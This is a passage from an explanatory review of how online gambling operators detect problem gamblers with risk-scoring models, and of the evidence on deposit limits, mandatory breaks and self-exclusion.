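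Detecting existing harm is still worthwhile, because an operator that notices Marta's bad week in May can try to prevent another in June. But the operator needs recent data, and all 31 studies condensed their records into longer periods, typically between one month and a year. A monthly total for May would come too late to prevent that week's harm. To forecast harm better, researchers would probably need to survey the same customers several times because, as PwC acknowledges, a single PGSI score doesn't show when a problem began.

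### Customers with several accounts

An operator usually sees only what customers do on its own site. In PwC's survey, about 75% of problem gamblers used more than one gambling site and 13% used more than five, while roughly half of people who scored zero on the PGSI used more than one. Most problem gamblers also gambled in betting shops, casinos or other physical venues.

If Marta loses £800 a month split equally between four sites, each site records a loss of £200. A monthly threshold of £500 would flag her if the sites pooled their records, but no site would flag her on its own. Splitting her play also makes the training data misleading. Her score on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) reflects her gambling on all four sites, so researchers with data from only one will see a problem gambler with modest losses.

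PwC found signs of this in its data. Problem gamblers who looked like light users of the site under study were especially likely to gamble on several others. PwC therefore restricted its later analysis to the four groups of customers with the clearest signs of risk. This gave its models cleaner data but left out many of the people a single operator is least able to identify. The opposite error is also possible because, as *Gamblers’ Perception of the Playscan Risk Assessment* points out, several people may share one account.

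PwC recommended looking into detection across operators, starting with the privacy limits on sharing customer data. The established schemes share much simpler information, a customer's request to be locked out. Sweden introduced a national self-exclusion register, Spelpaus, in 2019. It covers all licensed gambling, online and in venues (Håkansson and Widinghoff, 2020, *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion*). In Britain, the GAMSTOP register also extended self-exclusion across operators, according to *The Efficacy of Voluntary Self-Exclusions in Reducing Gambling*. Håkansson and Åkesson (2022) studied the Swedish system in *Multi-operator Self-exclusion as a Harm Reduction Measure in Problem Gambling*, when national systems were still rare, and warned that people could get round it by using foreign sites.

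Operators can't see from these registers what a customer has bet or lost elsewhere. The registers may also make self-exclusion a worse label, because one request blocks a person from every licensed site, including those where they hardly played. The Gambling Commission's planned financial checks should reveal some financial trouble that began on other sites, but they won't show an operator the bets that caused it.

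## How accurate the risk scores are

Even among studies that use PGSI scores, probably the best label available, the models' accuracy ranges from modest to impressive. Much of the difference comes from which customers the researchers included. A model that does well in a study can also be wrong about most of the people it flags on a real site.

### Building a model in five steps

The 2026 study by Auer and Griffiths is fairly typical of how researchers build a model. Its data came from a North American site that offers lottery games, casino games, bingo and sports betting.

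1. Aggregate the records. The researchers took each player's bets, deposits and withdrawals from the 30 days before that player completed the PGSI.
2. Compute the features, which are the numbers that go into the model. They used 23, including age, number of deposits, minutes played and the share of money bet on casino games.
3. Train the model. Software searched the data of 80% of the players for a formula linking the features to the label, a PGSI score of 8 or more.
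4. Test the model on the other 20%. These people played no part in the training, so a formula that merely fits the quirks of the training group will do badly on them.
5. Set a threshold for the risk scores that the model produces.

Auer and Griffiths tried five kinds of model. The simplest, logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total, z, into a probability between 0 and 1:

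probability of problem gambling = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training finds the weights that best fit the data. In this study, the weight for deposits meant that each extra deposit in the month raised the odds of problem gambling by 1.8%, with the other features unchanged. Problem gamblers averaged 34 deposits and other players averaged 14. That gap of 20 deposits raises the odds by about 43% (1.018^20 ≈ 1.43).

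A random forest, another of the five, builds many decision trees and combines their answers. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the player made more than three deposits a day. A random forest can pick up combinations that a simple logistic regression misses, such as a marker that matters only for young players. But its results are harder to explain to a customer who asks why the site flagged them.

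### Two ways to grade a ranking

Researchers usually grade a model by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the chance that the model gives a random person with the problem a higher score than a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two problem gamblers score 80 and 40, and three other customers score 60, 30 and 10. There are six ways to pair a problem gambler with another customer, and the problem gambler scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-positive rate (the share of people without the problem whom the model flags) at every possible threshold.

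AUC does not depend on the base rate. Suppose the site has 300 other customers instead of three, with 100 at each of the scores 60, 30 and 10. The AUC is still 0.83, but a threshold of 50 now flags one problem gambler and 100 other customers, instead of one of each, so precision falls from 50% to about 1%.

A precision-recall curve shows this kind of failure because it plots precision against the hit rate (also called recall) at every threshold. Like the AUC, the area under this curve has a maximum of 1, but a random ranking scores about the same as the base rate instead of 0.5. The two measures can rank models differently. In Auer and Griffiths' study, logistic regression had the highest AUC (0.789, compared with 0.776 for the random forest), but the random forest had the largest area under the precision-recall curve (0.463, compared with 0.382 for logistic regression).

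### PwC's model of four British sites

The most impressive published figures are among the oldest and come from PwC's 2017 report. PwC matched its survey answers to up to two years of account data. To get a clearer signal, it built its model only on the 675 problem gamblers and the 3,947 people who scored zero on the PGSI. This excluded everyone who scored from 1 to 7, who made up more than half of the respondents and are the hardest to classify. It also raised the share of problem gamblers from 6.3% of respondents to 14.6% of the people used to build the model.

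PwC added information in stages. For the hit rates and precision below, it flagged the 20% of customers with the highest scores.

| Information in the model | AUC | Hit rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics, including survey answers about work and family | 0.751 | 45.3% | 33.2% |
| The same, plus ten behavioural markers | 0.905 | 73.3% | 53.5% |

Problem gamblers placed more and larger bets on the days they played, deposited more often and were more erratic in timing and amounts. They placed a smaller share of their bets on Saturdays (21%, compared with 32% for people who scored zero), perhaps because many casual customers bet mainly on weekend football. Two of the ten markers, night-time betting and failed deposits, relied on data that some operators hadn't supplied. Leaving out these two markers lowered the AUC only to 0.903, but PwC had filled in the missing data with averages,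 so it probably underestimated their value.

One week of betting data improved the model a great deal, and the gains levelled off with three to six months of data. This is encouraging for early detection, but PwC warned that the result might not apply to a new customer's first week. The week tested was a recent one, and most of the customers had held their accounts for years.

PwC also used software to sort customers into nine groups by how often, how much and how erratically they bet. Four of the groups contained 40% of the customers and 78% of the problem gamblers. PwC compared three thresholds within these four groups, where 33.5% of customers were problem gamblers.

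| Threshold | How PwC chose it | Hit rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep flagging while the next customers in the ranking are likelier than average to be problem gamblers | 81.3% | 62.3% |
| Middle | Make as few errors as possible in total | 61.9% | 71.2% |
| High | Treat a false alarm as three times as bad as a missed problem gambler | 16.3% | 85.2% |

At the high threshold, six of every seven people the system flags are problem gamblers, but it misses five of every six problem gamblers in these groups. It also does not cover the other five groups, which contain 22% of problem gamblers, so it identifies only about 13% of those in the whole sample. Setting a separate threshold for each of the four groups raised the share identified within them at the strictest setting from 16.3% to 25.8%, with almost the same precision. PwC offered the thresholds as illustrations and left the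 industry to decide how to balance false alarms against missed cases.

A score that summarises a year of play might hardly move after one terrible week like Marta's, so PwC also looked for "daily triggers", unusual changes from one day of betting to the next. It searched about 434,000 betting days in the four groups for patterns found mostly among problem gamblers, and kept 39. One suggested rule for heavy casino players would flag anyone who places more than 800 bets in a day and then at least 50% more on the next betting day. The triggers picked out 36% of the problem gamblers who bet large sums erratically, but only 11% of those who bet small sums on sport almost every day. Because PwC chose the triggers to fit the customers it studied, some would probably fail on new customers.

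### Why other models score lower

No other PGSI-based model that Auer and Griffiths summarise, or built themselves, reaches 0.905.

| Customers | Number | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Loto-Québec's site, several products | 9,145 | 0.84 |
| French poker, horse-race and sports bettors | 8,172 | 0.72 to 0.82 |
| North American site, without lottery-only players | 963 | 0.79 |
| French lottery and scratch-card players | 5,404 | 0.63 to 0.76 |
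| Online poker players | 14,261 | 0.73 |
| European online casino players | 945 | 0.73 |

These figures don't show that PwC had better methods, because separating people who score zero from people who score 8 or more is easier than also having to place someone who scores 6. The Quebec model probably benefited from another kind of easy case. Its sample included anyone who had placed even one bet in the past year, and Auer and Griffiths suspect this raised the AUC, because people who hardly gamble are easy to distinguish from people with a serious problem.

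Auer and Griffiths started with 1,611 players but excluded the 648 who played only the lottery. Just 6.3% of those 648 were problem gamblers, so a model that included them could have done well by classifying lottery players as low risk. Of the remaining 963 players, 168 were problem gamblers.

On the test group, logistic regression had a hit rate of 52% and a precision of 23%. The published percentages fit a test group of 193 people, 29 of them problem gamblers. Logistic regression flagged 65 people, of whom 15 were problem gamblers. The random forest flagged 11, of whom three were problem gamblers, yet its accuracy was 82%, compared with 67% for logistic regression. A system that flagged nobody would have been 85% accurate. The test group had so few problem gamblers that correctly flagging one more would raise the hit rate by over three percentage points, so the study can't show which kind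 of model is best.

The French figures come from *Development and validation of a prediction model for online gambling problems*, whose models sorted players into four PGSI categories instead of two. The model for poker, racing and sports correctly classified 84% of people with no problem and 85% of problem gamblers, but only 24% of those at low risk and 12% of those at moderate risk. The model for lottery and scratch-card players correctly classified none of the moderate-risk group. About 43 of these players (0.8%) were problem gamblers, so this model's results are very uncertain.

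The French model's poor accuracy in the middle of the risk range is a serious problem for prevention. Operators would ideally reach people before they develop a severe problem, but at that stage their betting looks much like everyone else's. The poor accuracy in this range also helps to explain PwC's high AUC, since PwC left out the people whom the French model classified least accurately.

### Do the amounts of money matter?

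A model that worked without data on how much people spend would avoid some of the errors that fixed spending thresholds cause with rich and poor customers. It might also transfer more easily between countries with different incomes and currencies. Auer and Griffiths tested whether such a model could work by comparing two logistic regressions. The smaller one used behavioural features, such as the number of bets and deposits and the minutes played. The larger one also used the amounts of money bet, deposited, won and lost.

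Auer and Griffiths compared the two models by log-likelihood, which measures how probable the observed labels are under each model. The smaller model scored −94.62 and the larger one −99.55, where closer to zero is better. They concluded that behaviour is enough to explain self-reported problem gambling.

However, the larger model can't score worse than the smaller one if researchers fit both in the ordinary way to the same people. It includes everything in the smaller model, so setting the weight of each money feature to zero would give exactly the same score. The two figures most likely come from the 193 people in the test group. For all 963 players, giving everyone the same 17% chance of being a problem gambler would produce a log-likelihood of about −446, and a model with an AUC of 0.79 would still be far from −95.

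A larger model can do worse on new people, because its extra features may have fitted chance patterns in the training data. But the significance test that Auer and Griffiths used assumes ordinary fitting to the same data, so it wouldn't apply in that case. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence, from about 29 problem gamblers, that amounts of money add little to the model.

Operators can probably detect problem gambling without using exact amounts of money. In a study of 1,743 online casino players in the UK, Canada and Spain, which Auer and Griffiths summarise, behavioural features such as frequent deposits within a session, account depletion and past self-exclusion predicted problem gambling as well as the amounts of money did. But the two kinds of feature overlap. Someone who deposits 34 times a month will usually deposit more in total than someone who deposits 14 times, so a model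 that counts deposits still contains a good deal of information about money. PwC's final model also kept average bet size as a marker.

Another approach is to give the model more information about customers' finances. Researchers at the University of Sydney trained five algorithms to distinguish high-risk betting customers from the rest, again using the PGSI. They then expanded the best one to compare 30 days of account data with six months. They also used survey answers about income, the share of income spent on bets, employment and other betting accounts, which operators usually can't see. An operator could use such a model only for customers who agree to answer, and people hiding a problem have a reason to refuse. In PwC's study, survey questions that covered work and family but not income raised the AUC of the demographic model only from 0.741 to 0.751.

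### Models go out of date

A model is trained on customer data from one period and then used to score customers later. In *30-Month revalidation to determine the temporal stability of machine learning models*, Murch, Kairouz and French (2023) tested how well two existing models still worked after 30 months. They also looked for causes of any decline and ways to restore the original performance.

Ghaharian and colleagues cite later work by Murch as evidence that models transfer poorly from one period to another. They list new regulations, new products and changes in the local economy as possible causes. For example, Great Britain has banned cancelling withdrawals, so a model trained in a country that still allows it may rely heavily on a marker that no longer exists on British sites. An operator therefore needs to survey its customers again from time to time to get fresh labels for checking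 its model.

### How the base rate changes precision

PwC acknowledged that its precision figures were probably too high because problem gamblers were overrepresented in its samples. Of every 1,000 people in its modelling sample, 146 were problem gamblers and 854 were not. The model flagged 200 people, including 107 of the 146 problem gamblers (73.3%). The other 93 were false alarms, so the false-positive rate was 93/854, or 10.9%.

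If the hit rate and the false-positive rate stay the same, this formula gives the precision at any base rate:

precision = (base rate × hit rate) / (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The table applies it to a site with 10,000 customers. The first base rate is Tran and colleagues' estimate for adults worldwide. The second is the rate among all of PwC's respondents, and the third is Tran and colleagues' estimate for people who play online casino games or slots.

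| Base rate | Problem gamblers flagged | Other customers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 103 of 140 | 1,075 | 9% |
| 6.3% | 462 of 630 | 1,021 | 31% |
| 15.8% | 1,158 of 1,580 | 918 | 56% |

More than half of the people a model flags on a casino site are problem gamblers, but with the same model the share falls to about one in 11 where problem gambling is as rare as in the general population. A better threshold can't fully solve this, because among 140 problem gamblers and 9,860 other customers, even a 1% false-positive rate produces about 99 false alarms.

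The real figures would probably be worse, because PwC measured false alarms only among people who scored zero on the PGSI. It found that people who scored from 1 to 7 had higher risk scores, so the model would flag a larger share of them. If the model flagged 20% of everyone without a gambling problem instead of 10.9%, precision at a base rate of 6.3% would fall from 31% to about 20%. Some of the extra flags would be useful, though, because a customer who scores 6 on the PGSI counts as a false alarm here but might well benefit from a message about spending.

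The base rate may also explain a drop in precision that PwC found. When PwC tested the model on customers whom one operator had excluded after an investigation, precision at the middle threshold was 49%, compared with 71% in the original sample. PwC suggested that the model might be oversensitive, or that the operator had overlooked some problem gamblers among its active customers. But PwC had calculated the new figure for a base rate of 14.6%, compared with 33.5% in the original. At the lower base rate, the original false-positive rate (about 12.6%) and the new hit rate (69%) give a precision of 48%. The change in base rate is therefore enough to produce a drop of this size, even if neither of PwC's explanations is right.

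How much low precision matters depends on what the system does when it flags someone. A precision of 9% may be acceptable if the system sends an email with last month's losses. It would be hard to defend if the system imposed spending limits, because about ten of every 11 people restricted would not have a problem.

### What accuracy would gamblers accept?

In *Online Gamblers' Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Murch, French and Kairouz (2025) asked 107 Canadian online gamblers to rate how well 36 imaginary detection systems worked, how fair they were and whether they were good enough for real-world use. Bar charts showed how often each system missed people with gambling problems and how often it wrongly flagged people without them, with separate bars for older and younger people.

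On average, the systems that participants were likely to consider ready for use correctly flagged about 74% of people with a problem and wrongly flagged about 31% of people without one. Murch and colleagues proposed these figures as minimum standards and found that most published models did not meet them when first tested.

But the charts didn't tell participants how common gambling problems are. If 6.3% of a site's customers have a problem, a system that barely meets these standards has a precision of about 14%, so roughly six of every seven people it flags don't have a problem. Participants might have been less tolerant of false alarms if they had seen that figure, and Murch and colleagues acknowledge that showing numbers of people instead of percentages could change the answers.

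Participants also gave lower ratings to systems that worked better for one age group than for the other. Models that use demographics can have this problem. In PwC's demographic model, the riskiest profile was a young, unmarried man who had just opened an account and was looking for work. A model like that will tend to raise more false alarms among young men and miss more problem gamblers among older women.

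Murch and colleagues found that hardly any developers had checked for differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Auer and Griffiths reported that their random forest was about equally accurate for men and women and across age groups. But when a model flags almost nobody, similar accuracy is weak evidence that it treats those groups fairly.

### Thresholds that few customers reach

Some operators use a points table instead of a trained model. Five large gambling companies worked with the Senet Group, an industry body, to develop nine "Markers of Harm", including failed deposits, late-night gambling and more frequent deposits. Each marker scores from 0 (no risk) to 3 (high risk), so the total runs from 0 to 27 (Auer and Griffiths, 2022). Some markers measure sudden changes, such as a deposit 2.5 times the customer's six-month average, and others measure high levels, such as 20 deposits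 in 28 days. A total of 8 or 9 triggers the first level of intervention, 10 to 14 the second, and 15 or more the third.

McAuliffe, Louderback and colleagues (2022) applied the nine markers to two groups of bwin's sports bettors, one from 2005 to 2007 and one from 2015 to 2017. Very few scored high enough to trigger an intervention, but later accounts of the result differ. Marionneau and colleagues say that fewer than 1% of bettors ever crossed a threshold, while Auer and Griffiths say that fewer than 1% did so on an average day.

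The difference could be large. With 1% of customers crossing a threshold each day, the system would reach 30% of customers within a month if they were always different people, but little more than 1% if they were mostly the same people. The lower figure seems closer to the truth, because several markers cover weeks or months of behaviour, so someone who scores highly on Monday will usually still do so on Tuesday.

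If fewer than 1% of customers ever cross a threshold, the system can't find most problem gamblers, however well it ranks them. On a site where 6.3% of customers have a gambling problem, flagging 1% of customers would find at most 16% of the problem gamblers, even if every flag were correct. Customers with the highest scores were also very likely to be among the top 1% or 6% by number of bets or money staked. The markers may therefore do little more than identify the heaviest bettors, whom the operator could find by listing its biggest customers.

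### Vendors' claims and a common test

Companies that sell or operate detection systems advertise much better results. Ghaharian and colleagues cite claims of over 80% accuracy from Sustainable Interaction, 87% from Mindway AI and over 90% from the gambling company Entain. These figures don't show which system is best. One company may count only severe cases as risky, while another includes moderate ones. They may have tested their systems on groups with different rates of problem gambling, or on the same customers they used for training. No outsider has checked the figures, and companies with poor results don't have to publish them.

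An accuracy figure can be correct without showing that a model's hit rate is very low, as with Auer and Griffiths' random forest. Ghaharian and colleagues warn that without a fair comparison, operators may choose a system because it is cheap and easy to install.

Better reporting would help, but it can't adjust for differences between the customers in each test. Ghaharian and colleagues therefore propose a benchmark, meaning shared datasets with fixed tasks and agreed measures of success. Other fields have used benchmarks for decades. Since 1998, for example, researchers have used the same collection of 70,000 images to compare systems that read handwritten digits.

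The gambling benchmark would include datasets for different products, for new and long-standing customers, and for periods ranging from a single session to many months. In one proposed task, a model would use only a casino player's first seven days of activity to predict whether they would score 5 or more on the PGSI six months later. This would test whether a model can forecast harm, which most existing studies don't measure.

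Developers could take the test without publishing their code. They could run their model on the shared data and submit its predictions, which the organisers would check against labels they had kept secret. This protects trade secrets, but the organisers can't see how a developer produced the predictions. Alternatively, developers could give the organisers a working copy of the model to run on hidden data. This would make the results more trustworthy but take more work.

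Getting the data is probably the greatest obstacle. The closest thing to a benchmark so far is a public dataset from bwin, which is old, covers one company and labels people by their reason for closing an account. Operators regard customer records as commercially sensitive, but a regulator could require them to share the records, and an independent research institute could combine data from several countries. The datasets would have to be large, since a random sample of 10,000 people contains only about 140 problem gamblers at a base rate of 1.4%. They would also need regular updates, because a model that does well on old data may fail on today's products.

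Researchers would still disagree about the right label. Ghaharian and colleagues suggest several tasks with different definitions of risk, each clear enough for others to reproduce. A system might then predict self-exclusion well and PGSI scores badly, but a buyer would at least know what it can detect.

Spain's gambling regulator has a legal mandate to create a single detection model that every licensed operator must use. This would end vendors' competing claims in Spain, but the regulator would still need good data to find out how many problem gamblers its model misses.

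## Do limits, breaks and self-exclusion reduce gambling?

A risk score helps Marta only if the operator's response changes how she gambles. The most direct responses restrict play, from a spending limit that she can ignore to a year-long ban from every licensed site. Researchers usually judge these tools by how much money or time customers spend on one site. Few studies measure harm itself, for example by giving customers the PGSI before and after, so the evidence usually shows only that people gambled less on that site.

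### Limits that customers choose

A deposit limit caps the money a customer can pay into an account over a day, week or month. A daily deposit limit of £100 would have blocked Marta's third £50 deposit. A loss limit caps net losses, a wagering limit caps the total staked, and a time limit caps the hours of play. A customer with £400 of last month's winnings in her account could lose all of it under a monthly deposit limit of £100, but only £100 of it under a monthly loss limit of £100.

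*Limit-setting in online gambling* (Marionneau, Luoma et al., 2025) compared the rules in 30 European countries. Where the rules covered changes to a limit, customers could lower it almost immediately but had to wait 24 hours to seven days to raise it. Time limits are less common than money limits and may change gambling less. *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* (Tørdal, Leino and Pallesen, 2025) cites an Austrian study of 5,000 players who chose limits. Money limits mostly changed their gambling more than time limits did.

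Most customers don't set a limit unless they have to. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies psychology to public policy, reports that only about one in five gambling accounts in the UK uses a deposit limit, and that more than a third of those limits are above £50,000. Poor design may be part of the reason, as the team's *Behavioural Audit of Gambling Management Tools* (2024) reports that information about the tools was hard to find on some sites.

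In surveys by Gambling Research Australia (2022), over 93% of bettors with a deposit limit found it helpful, and in one of the surveys about a quarter said it blocked a deposit at least once a week. This doesn't show that people lose less overall, because a bettor whose deposit is blocked can wait a week or use another site.

### Prompts to set a limit

Customers who set limits differ from the start from those who don't, so comparing the two groups can't show whether limits work. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) reports a randomised trial, which avoids this problem. Paf, an operator based in Finland's Åland Islands, randomly assigned new customers to one of three prompts or to none. The prompts asked customers how much they were prepared to spend in a week, and customers could decline to answer. For the next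 90 days, the researchers followed the 4,328 customers who mainly played slots.

| When the prompt appeared | Customers | Set a limit | Lost money overall | Median net loss (whole sample = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,065 | 6.5% | 79.2% | 99.8 |
| At registration | 1,098 | 45.0% | 79.1% | 100.0 |
| Before the first deposit | 1,110 | 38.8% | 80.5% | 100.0 |
| After the first deposit | 1,055 | 21.9% | 77.5% | 99.8 |

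The prompts led customers to set many more limits but had no detectable effect on losses. They had no clear effect among the most active tenth of customers either, though this comparison had only about 100 people in each group. Many customers had little gambling to reduce, since half played on three days or fewer and about a quarter never came back after the first day. Others chose a limit too high to matter, and roughly a third of those who set a limit later raised or removed it.

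The trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Among customers who lost money, the margin of error runs from about 20% lower losses with a prompt to about 7% higher. The trial also tested the effect of prompting customers to set a limit, not the effect of the limit itself, since more than half of the prompted customers never set one.

In the same data, among customers who saw no prompt, those who set a limit and kept to it lost about 2.8 times as much as those who set none. Among customers who saw the prompt at registration, those who set a limit and kept to it lost about a third less than those who set none. The difference is probably because people who look for a limit unprompted are heavy gamblers who are already worried, while a prompt at registration also attracts cautious people who would have spent little anyway. Ivanova and colleagues suggest treating it as a possible marker of harm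 when a customer sets a limit unprompted, or raises or removes any limit.

Prompts have even less effect on established customers. In *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, Heirene and Gainsbury report a trial with 26,560 regular customers of four Australian betting sites, most of whom received messages about deposit limits. Within days, 0.71% of those who got a message had set a limit, compared with 0.08% of those who didn't, a difference of about six people per 1,000. All of them had declined to set a limit a few months earlier, so they were hard to persuade. In an earlier British trial, between 3.3% and 4.4% of customers set a limit, perhaps because operators sent the messages to people whom their risk systems had flagged.

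Heirene and Gainsbury also compared 153 people who set a limit with 153 who didn't. Average bets and net losses fell more among the limit-setters, but only among people with low to moderate spending. There were too few heavy spenders to tell whether limits helped them. The researchers adjusted for earlier spending, which helps account for people who set a limit after an unusually bad month and would have returned to normal anyway. They couldn't adjust for motivation, and some people who set a limit may have already decided to cut down and would have spent less without it.

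The design of a deposit-limit form strongly affects the limits people set. In 2020 the Behavioural Insights Team invited 45,000 bet365 customers to set a limit, and 4% did. Some chose from the usual menu, which included very high amounts, while others typed a figure into an empty box. The empty box led to limits 46% lower than the menu did. Average deposits over the next 30 days were also lower (£361 compared with £446), but with only 1,731 limit-setters in the trial, this difference could easily be due to chance.

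A follow-up trial (Behavioural Insights Team, 2021) added a "commitment device". Customers wrote down why they were setting a limit, or wrote advice to another player, and later got reminders of what they had written. This made no significant difference to deposits, and fewer people seem to have set a limit.

Default amounts look more promising, but the evidence comes from hypothetical choices rather than real gambling. In an online experiment with 2,114 adults, the Behavioural Insights Team required some people to set a limit in a box already filled in with £50, which they could change. Their average limit was £62, compared with £80 for people who had to fill in an empty box. The bet365 trial suggests that lower limits may not reduce deposits by as much.

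### Limits that everyone must have

Compulsory limits remove the problem of low uptake. In autumn 2024, Marionneau and colleagues found some compulsory limits in 11 of the 30 countries, but only seven had a legal maximum. In Sweden, for example, customers must set a limit but can choose any amount, and the operator has to contact anyone who picks more than 10,000 kronor (about €880) a month. *What do they say they are doing?*, a 2025 analysis of Swedish operators' plans, found that operators often let customers exceed their limits if the customers say they can afford it.

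These are some of the stricter national caps at that time:

| Country | Cap | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Losses of 20,000 kroner (€1,700) a month, including at most 7,500 kroner (€640) on online casino games | Separately at each of two state-controlled monopolies |
| Finland | Losses of €500 a day and €2,000 a month on fast games | The state monopoly |
| Germany | Deposits of €1,000 a month | All licensed operators combined |
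| Belgium | Deposits of €200 a week | Separately at each operator |

Germany's system is unusual because it covers many competing companies. The regulator keeps a central file of each customer's limit, so someone who has deposited €600 on one licensed site can deposit only €400 in total on the others that month. Customers can apply for a limit of up to €10,000 if they provide proof of their finances every year and accept a separate cap on losses. An operator can give up to 1% of its active customers a limit between €10,000 and €30,000.

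A cap can only change the behaviour of people who would otherwise exceed it. *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008) studied 47,000 sports bettors who joined bwin in February 2005. That September, bwin introduced caps of €1,000 in 24 hours and €5,000 in 30 days, and customers could also set their own lower limits. By February 2007, only 160 people (0.3%) had tried to exceed either kind of limit.

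The distribution of deposits explains why. Among the other customers, half never deposited more than €50 in any 30-day period, 90% never more than €500, and 99% never more than €3,768. Almost all of them therefore stayed below a cap of €5,000, while a cap of €1,000 would have affected about one customer in 20.

Among the few who did hit a limit, gambling got slightly worse afterwards. Their average bet on the result of a match or event rose from €21 to €44, although they placed somewhat fewer bets per day. The share who lost at least 80% of what they staked on such bets rose from 11% to 25%. Only five of the 160 stopped depositing. Broda and colleagues had no comparison group, and people probably hit a limit while their gambling is already growing, so these changes don't show that the limit made it worse.

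Broda and colleagues argue that high caps may still be necessary to prevent enormous losses and bankruptcy. That seems right, but much smaller losses can harm a person on an ordinary income. In *Development of lower-risk guidelines for online sports and race betting in Australia*, Heirene, Chandrakumar and colleagues (2026) provisionally advise people to deposit no more than 2% of their household's pre-tax income per month, which is €80 for a household earning €4,000 a month. Germany's €1,000 cap would match the guideline only for a household earning €50,000 a month.

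Marionneau and colleagues found little research evaluating compulsory gambling limits, and they called in particular for a study of the German system. *‘Playing to extinction’*, a 2025 article on gambling and suicide, describes Norway's system of accounts and loss limits as effective. Norway extended its compulsory limits to horse betting in 2021, and surveys found fewer gambling problems there in 2022 than in 2019. But the pandemic fell in the same period, and the surveys can't separate the effect of the limits from that of other changes.

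In 2022, Sweden's state-owned operator, Svenska Spel, cut the maximum monthly deposit for customers aged 18 and 19 to 1,000 kronor (about €88). By the company's own estimate, the share of this group whose gambling was potentially harmful fell from 9% to 3%. The size of the fall is encouraging, but it could partly reflect teenagers moving to other sites.

The limit a person chooses under a compulsory system can still be useful as a marker. Tørdal and colleagues studied 104,413 customers who bet on horses with Norway's Norsk Rikstoto in both 2021 and 2023. Of those whose last limit in 2021 was 5,000 kroner or less, monitoring software rated 2% as at moderate or high risk at some point in 2023. For those with a limit between 12,001 and 20,000 kroner, the figure was 46%. Flagging only this second group would have picked out 11% of customers and about 59% of those the software later rated as at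 risk. The real figures would probably be lower, because the software used changes in loss limits as an input. The study also can't show whether the limits reduced anyone's gambling.

### Enforced breaks

An enforced break interrupts play after a set time to give people a chance to calm down and reconsider. By 2020, Norway's other monopoly, Norsk Tipping, was already stopping online players for 90 seconds after an hour of continuous gambling. *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) describes a five-week trial in which the company randomly assigned players to breaks of 90 seconds, five minutes or 15 minutes. A message counted down the time, and players in the trial groups could click a button to log out. The control group, about 60% of players, kept the usual break.

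Longer breaks led people to stay away for longer after the break ended, and the 15-minute break had a disproportionately large effect. Longer breaks also led more players to stop for the day. But once people returned, they bet as much as before. Most of the effect disappeared after the trial, when everyone went back to 90-second breaks, and the remaining effect was mainly among players who had taken many long breaks.

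Some researchers have worried that breaks could increase the craving to play. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* summarises an earlier study of 7,190 players on Norwegian gambling machines. It found that people spent more in the 24 hours after a forced 90-second stop than people who had chosen to stop just before the hour was up, but those who chose to stop were probably already less absorbed in the game. The randomised trial is better evidence, and it found no increase in betting after longer breaks. By autumn 2024, Norway required a 15-minute break after an hour of online casino play, and Germany required five minutes after an hour on online slots.

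### Self-exclusion

*The Efficacy of Voluntary Self-Exclusions in Reducing Gambling* followed 3,203 customers of a British online casino who had self-excluded in 2021 or 2022. Of the 1,820 who chose exclusions of 38 days or less, 75.3% gambled on the site again, typically within a week of the exclusion ending. Of the 1,383 who chose 90 days or more, 12 (0.9%) gambled there again.

The researchers matched some of the customers who had self-excluded with similar customers who hadn't. Those who returned staked about as much as their matches. A month's exclusion therefore seems to pause people's gambling but do little to reduce it afterwards.

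Customers chose the length of their exclusion themselves, and someone who asks for a year away is probably more determined to stop than someone who asks for a month. The long-term group had also staked less before excluding themselves. The researchers had data from only one casino, so some of the 99% who never returned may have been gambling on another site. For these reasons, the results don't establish that operators should make all exclusions long.

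Results from studies elsewhere are mixed. *Self-Exclusion among Online Poker Gamblers* compared 4,887 people who had self-excluded from a poker site with 4,451 matched players. Self-exclusion was followed by lower losses and less time playing over the next 12 months, but it made no significant difference to the losses of the heaviest spenders.

The only randomised evidence here comes from a French trial of a seven-day exclusion with 60 gamblers. It found no effect on the money or time people spent gambling, although they felt more able to stop over the following two months. *Online gambling's moderators* (Caillon, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues, 2015) sets out the trial's protocol, which barred anyone who scored 8 or more on the Canadian index from which the PGSI comes. The trial therefore left out the people for whom self-exclusion is most important.

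People who exclude themselves from one gambling site can still use others. National registers such as Sweden's Spelpaus instead block them from all licensed operators. A Spelpaus ban lasts one, three, six or 12 months. *Who chooses to enroll in a new national gambling self-exclusion system?* reports that 19,900 people joined in the first month and more than 41,000 by September 2019. *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) reports a survey in which 9% of people who had gambled in the past year said they had self-excluded.

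Many people who self-exclude gamble anyway. *A Longitudinal Study of Gambling Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic in Sweden* cites a survey in which 38% of self-excluded people had gambled despite the ban. In its own sample, 61% of those who had self-excluded reported gambling at follow-up, though some of their bans may have expired by then, and some of these people may have played charity lotteries, which the self-exclusion register mostly doesn't cover. In a study by Håkansson and Åkesson of 85 people seeking treatment, the figure was 68%, counting only gambling on unlicensed sites. That is probably too high for self-excluders in general, because people whose bans worked would be less likely to need treatment.

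### Gambling elsewhere

The main objection to all these tools is that people may move their gambling instead of reducing it. Suppose a cap cuts a customer's monthly losses on one site from €2,000 to €1,000, but he then loses €600 a month on another. His losses fall by 50% in the first operator's records but by only 20% in total. Nearly all the studies above used records from a single operator, which would not include the €600. Heirene and Gainsbury had data from four sites but still couldn't tell whether people who set a limit had moved their betting elsewhere.

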